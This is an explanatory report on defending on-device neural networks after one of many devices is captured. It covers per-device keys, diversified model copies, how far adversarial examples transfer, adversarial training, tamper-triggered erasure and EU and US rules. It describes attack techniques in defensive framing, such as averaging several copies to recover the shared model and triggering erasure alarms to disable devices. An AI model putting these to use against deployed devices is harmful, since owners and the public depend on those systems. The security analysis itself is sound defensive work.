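| Split model with disguised weights | Direct reading of the weights | Directions of the weight columns | About 0.9 seconds per BERT block in a prototype | Two attacks in 2026 |
| Masking | Predicting single values | Combined signals from several shares, structure | Four multiplications for one if both values are split, larger chip | Mostly small or binarised networks |
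| Shuffling | Knowing when the chip uses a weight | Sums over all possible moments, structure | Extra time and random numbers | About 9 to 81 times as many traces for nine weights, in theory |
| Random weight versions (Edge TPU) | Part of the weight leakage | Inputs, structure, remaining leakage | 2.6 to 5.6 times slower, model up to 4.3 times larger | Leakage tests with 20,000 and 100,000 traces, no attempt to recover weights |

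## Can many devices be protected when one of them is captured?

A manufacturer with thousands of units in other people's hands should expect someone to extract the model from one of them eventually. Oesch and colleagues recommend planning for this by limiting the value of an extracted model. The damage depends on how much the captured device shares with the others.

### One key or many

Suppose a manufacturer encrypts the model with the same key on all 1,000 of its cameras. An attacker who extracts the key from one camera can decrypt the file on any other, and every later update. If each camera has its own key, the extracted key decrypts only the files meant for that camera.

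But if all 1,000 files contain the same weights, an attacker who opens one has the weights used on every device. Unique keys therefore protect only what differs between devices, such as recordings, login credentials or an individual model.

Unique keys help the manufacturer recover after a camera is captured. The manufacturer can encrypt a new model once with a fresh key, then encrypt that key separately for every camera except the captured one. With 32-byte keys, this adds only about 32 kilobytes for 1,000 cameras. The Autopilot key that a team extracted from a Tesla in 2023 was unique to one computer, according to CCC, so Tesla could in principle block that computer without affecting other cars.

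A server can also require proof that a device is running approved software before sending the device the model's key. Oesch and colleagues consider this one of the most useful roles for a trusted execution environment. However, an attacker who has extracted the key that signs the proof could probably fake it.

Some schemes lock a model to a key so that a copy gives wrong answers on other hardware. Oesch and colleagues report that researchers recovered information about the key for one such scheme, HPNN, from the locked model and its output scores, without reading the key from the device. Even if a scheme were secure, an attacker could still test inputs on the captured device.

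### Different weights, same weaknesses

Giving each device different weights does not help if the networks still compute the same function. For example, a manufacturer can reorder a layer's neurons and reorder the next layer's weights to match. This rearranges the weights without changing the network's outputs, so the same adversarial examples work on every device.

Oesch and colleagues discuss such changes as a way to make side-channel traces harder to average. A device could reorder and rescale its neurons each time it starts. To stop an attack from spreading to other devices, however, the manufacturer needs models that are about equally accurate on ordinary inputs but make different mistakes on altered inputs.

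### Models that devices retrain themselves

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposes that each device train its own models after it is sold. The device adds random noise to the factory model's weights and then retrains the model, for instance while an electric car is charging. An attacker who extracts the models from their own car therefore does not have the models used in other cars.

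Adversarial examples computed on a factory model fooled a separately trained network with the same architecture 6.72% of the time for handwritten digits, 17.3% for CIFAR-10 pictures and 7.17% for German traffic signs. The changes to the images were very faint, and stronger changes fooled the second network more often.

To lower the risk further, each device runs up to 20 retrained models and takes a majority vote. With suitable settings, the vote classified 98% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures and traffic signs correctly. Retraining 20 traffic-sign models took about 45 minutes on an Nvidia Jetson. Afterwards, every picture still has to pass through several models. If the device stopped as soon as enough models gave the same answer, it used 3 to 8 on average, depending on how much agreement it required.

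The networks were small, and the attacks targeted only the factory model. The device also has to store training data, which a thief could extract. A new model goes into service once it reaches an accuracy set by the manufacturer. A safety-critical update would normally get more testing than that.

### Cheaper copies for each customer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, looked for a way to make many copies without retraining. Their best method adds a small component Rᵢ to the shared model M, so that the scores of copy i for an input x are proportional to

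M(x) + Rᵢ(x)

Rᵢ uses secret random patterns to add many small, steep bumps to the scores. On ordinary pictures, one class usually scores much higher than the others, so the bumps rarely change the answer. But an attacker looking for a small change that alters the answer tends to follow the bumps, which are in different places in every copy.

The researchers attacked one copy with three methods that need only the winning label. They then tried the successful examples on another copy.

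| How the copies differ | Carried over, CIFAR-10 | Carried over, traffic signs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Extra cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5% to 27.0% | 5.4% to 7.8% | 96.3% | 3,800 seconds of training, 78 MB of storage |
| Added bumps | 2.5% to 9.2% | 0.5% to 8.4% | 94.5% | 2 KB of storage, 0.4 milliseconds per picture |
| Both | 2.5% to 5.3% | 0.1% to 2.3% | Not reported | Both of the above |

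These rates are low, but they depend on hardware protection stopping the attacker from reading the copy. An attacker who has extracted the whole copy could leave out Rᵢ and attack M, which is also in every other customer's copy. The added bumps suit a device whose owner can only query it, but would probably do little after an extraction.

### Why later tests found more transfer

The attacks in both experiments searched for the smallest change that would fool the first model. The resulting example lies just past that model's decision boundary, so a slightly different model often still classifies it correctly. An attacker who accepts a larger change can push the example further past the boundary.

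*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) studied 40 clients that trained a network together. Adversarial examples computed on another network, trained in the same way with a different random seed, reduced the attacked clients' accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 2%. Examples computed on the identical network reduced it to 0%.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports tests on ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seed. Attack patterns that each work on many pictures succeeded about as often on the other networks as on the ones used to compute them, or slightly less often. Retraining with a new seed is evidently an unreliable defence on its own.

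Two proposals from 2026 therefore change the weights more deliberately. *Mind Your Boundaries*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes BMO, which adds random noise to the direction of each neuron's weight vector but keeps its length. This takes one short calculation per device and no retraining. In the main tests, BMO blocked 68.68% of attacks developed on one device's copy of the network and used against another's, and accuracy fell by 1.08 percentage points.

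VeilNN, which Zhang and colleagues describe in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, adds noise to the weights and also splits, inserts and merges layers. It blocked 49.19% of attacks on average and reduced accuracy by about 3 points. In the same study, plain retraining blocked 44% of the weakest attacks and 30% of the strongest.

VeilNN may not be the weaker method, because its tests counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, while BMO's main tests counted only one particular wrong answer. In further tests with a stronger attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, BMO blocked only 35% to 62% of attempts, depending on the network. The strength of that attack is unclear, because the BMO paper gives the size of the pixel changes as 0.02 in one place and 0.05 in another.

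### An attacker with several copies

BMO and VeilNN each derive their copies from one original model, and anyone who obtains that original can attack all the copies much more effectively. Having the original raised the attack success rate against VeilNN from 45.51% to 80.03%. At its strongest setting, BMO blocked 89.33% of attacks made with another device's copy but only 45.99% of those made with the original.

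The manufacturer doesn't have to ship the original model, but an attacker might be able to estimate it from several devices. BMO's copies all have the same layout and independent noise, so averaging the weights of 100 copies would shrink the noise to roughly a tenth. VeilNN's changes to the layers should make this harder, because the weights no longer line up from one copy to the next.

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) tested a similar attack on the copies with added bumps. The attacker combines the scores of all the copies, so the bumps partly cancel out and the shared model remains. The attack's success rate rose in proportion to the number of copies. The researchers then made the bumps stronger where the two highest scores were very close or very far apart, and weaker in between. Against this version, the success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies,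 and the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%. With a different attack, the researchers could not tell whether the success rate had stopped rising at ten copies.

An attacker with suitable training data may not need a second device. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes training several networks with different seeds and looking for inputs that fool all of them. With more networks, the attack became nearly as effective as one computed on the target itself.

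A model can also be more exposed than its average attack success rate suggests. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), adversarial examples from a single source model fooled other detectors about 7% or 20% of the time, depending on the attack. When the researchers counted only the best result from many source models, nearly all the attacks succeeded. That is an upper limit, since a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which source to use.

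### A calculation for 1,000 devices

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an attacker captures one of 1,000 cameras, finds an input that fools it, and can show that input to all the others. If an input that fools one version has a 20% chance of fooling a camera with another version, the expected results are:

| Models in use | Cameras fooled |
|---|---|
| One model for all | Up to 1,000 |
| Ten versions, each on 100 cameras | About 280 |
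| A different version on every camera | About 200 |

With ten versions, the input fools the 100 cameras that share the captured model and about 180 of the other 900. Using 1,000 versions instead of ten prevents only about 80 more failures. Based on the training time that Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured, training 1,000 versions separately would take one graphics processor about 44 days, compared with less than 11 hours for ten. The manufacturer would also have to test every version and repeat the work for each update.

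The average of 20% could mean that each input fools a different fifth of the cameras, or that one input in five fools all of them and the rest fool none. In the latter case, an attacker who captures a second camera can find the inputs that fool every camera by testing them on it. Real models probably fall between these extremes. Oesch and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how an attack's success grows with the number of captured devices. They consider it an open question whether model diversity protects a large group of devices at all.

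Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If an attacker can show ten different inputs, each with an independent 20% chance of fooling any given camera, about 890 of the 1,000 cameras would be fooled at least once. Diversity helps most when the attacker gets one try and has to fool many devices at the same time, and less when fooling a single car is enough to cause a crash.

### Making every model harder to fool

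Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. If all devices share the hardened model, an attacker can use it to compute new adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with personalised models, in which each client mixes three jointly trained networks in its own proportions. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 when one client attacked the others.

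| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93% | 0% |
| One shared model, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% |
| Personalised models, adversarial training | 66% | 48% |

The combination worked best under attack, but errors on ordinary pictures rose from 7 in 100 to 34 in 100. That is too many for most products to justify as protection against a rare attack. Adversarial training did even worse in the tests of BMO and VeilNN, where it blocked none of the attacks transferred between identical models. Kim and colleagues' figure of 30% suggests that this result is too pessimistic in general, although they also measured 0% on a fake-news classifier.

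A second sensor can catch some attacks that fool every version of a model. Stickers may look like a lane marking to a car's camera, but its radar can still detect oncoming traffic. The second sensor has to measure something the attacker has not altered, and the car needs a safe response when the sensor readings conflict.

A device can also ask a person to decide when its networks disagree. When Song and colleagues' device did this for traffic signs, nearly all the attacks failed. At that setting, however, it also asked about one ordinary sign in 25, which would be too often for a driver.

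### Erasing the model after capture

A device that detects tampering can erase its model before the attacker reads it. The quickest way is to erase only the decryption key, which is a few dozen bytes, rather than several gigabytes of weights. Oesch and colleagues note that some programmable chips have voltage and temperature sensors and can erase their keys automatically.

Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026) describes military drones that neutralise their data when they detect tampering or lose contact. The company says a captured drone would then yield "nothing of value", but its published summary contains no test results. Ukrainian investigators could read the software of one Russian drone from its wreckage, and even simple encryption would have protected it better.

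Erasure creates a new way to attack the device. Oesch and colleagues warn that someone who can deliberately trigger the alarm might shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. If losing contact sets off the alarm, an attacker might also shut down a drone by jamming its radio. A false alarm on a doorbell camera means a service call, so its manufacturer can use a more sensitive trigger.

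The device must also have enough power to carry out the erasure. Keeping the key in memory that needs constant power helps, because the key disappears when the battery fails. But erasure can't undo a leak that left no sign of tampering, such as one picked up by a probe outside the case.

### Replacing the model

Once the manufacturer knows a device has been captured, it can block that device's credentials and send the others a new model. The devices should also refuse to reinstall the old version. A replacement trained on the same data with a new seed may still be vulnerable to many of the attacker's existing adversarial examples, so the manufacturer should test it against examples computed on the captured model. Devices that are rarely online will keep running the old model until they connect and update.

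Although an army usually knows when it has lost a drone, a company may never learn that a customer has opened a camera. If a model leaks, a hidden mark in each copy could show which device it came from. Oesch and colleagues note that the mark must survive further training and attackers who compare several copies, and must not implicate an innocent owner. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples might also be traceable, because the bumps in the attacker's copy leave an imprint on them. Neither method stops someone from using a stolen model in private.

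### What the law and certification require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, which include many consumer devices that run neural networks. It does not cover medical devices, type-approved cars or equipment made solely for defence, which are among the devices where an attack could do the most harm.

According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. *Getting ready for the CRA from compliance to confidence* (Fohrenbach, 2026) lists actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents as the events manufacturers must report. It is unclear whether a customer extracting the model from their own camera would count as either.

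Fohrenbach describes the Act as based on risk assessment over a product's whole life, with voluntary European standards to help manufacturers comply. The maker of a street camera could hardly leave physical attacks out of such an assessment, but this does not amount to a general duty to make every device withstand a power probe or a voltage fault.

Stricter checks apply to some products designed to resist tampering. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* explains that tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers need a third-party assessment, which can be EU certification at the "substantial" level. Devices with an enclosure that responds to tampering, such as payment terminals, belong to the highest-risk group. The European Commission's *Annexes for the CRA standardisation request* set 30 October 2026 as the due date for a standard on tamper-resistant microprocessors.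 These rules govern the chips and do not require a camera maker to use tamper-resistant ones.

The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels. At levels 3 and 4, a module with a removable cover must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens the cover. A certificate at either level is useful evidence that the keys are safe, but it does not cover weights that the device decrypts and processes outside the module.
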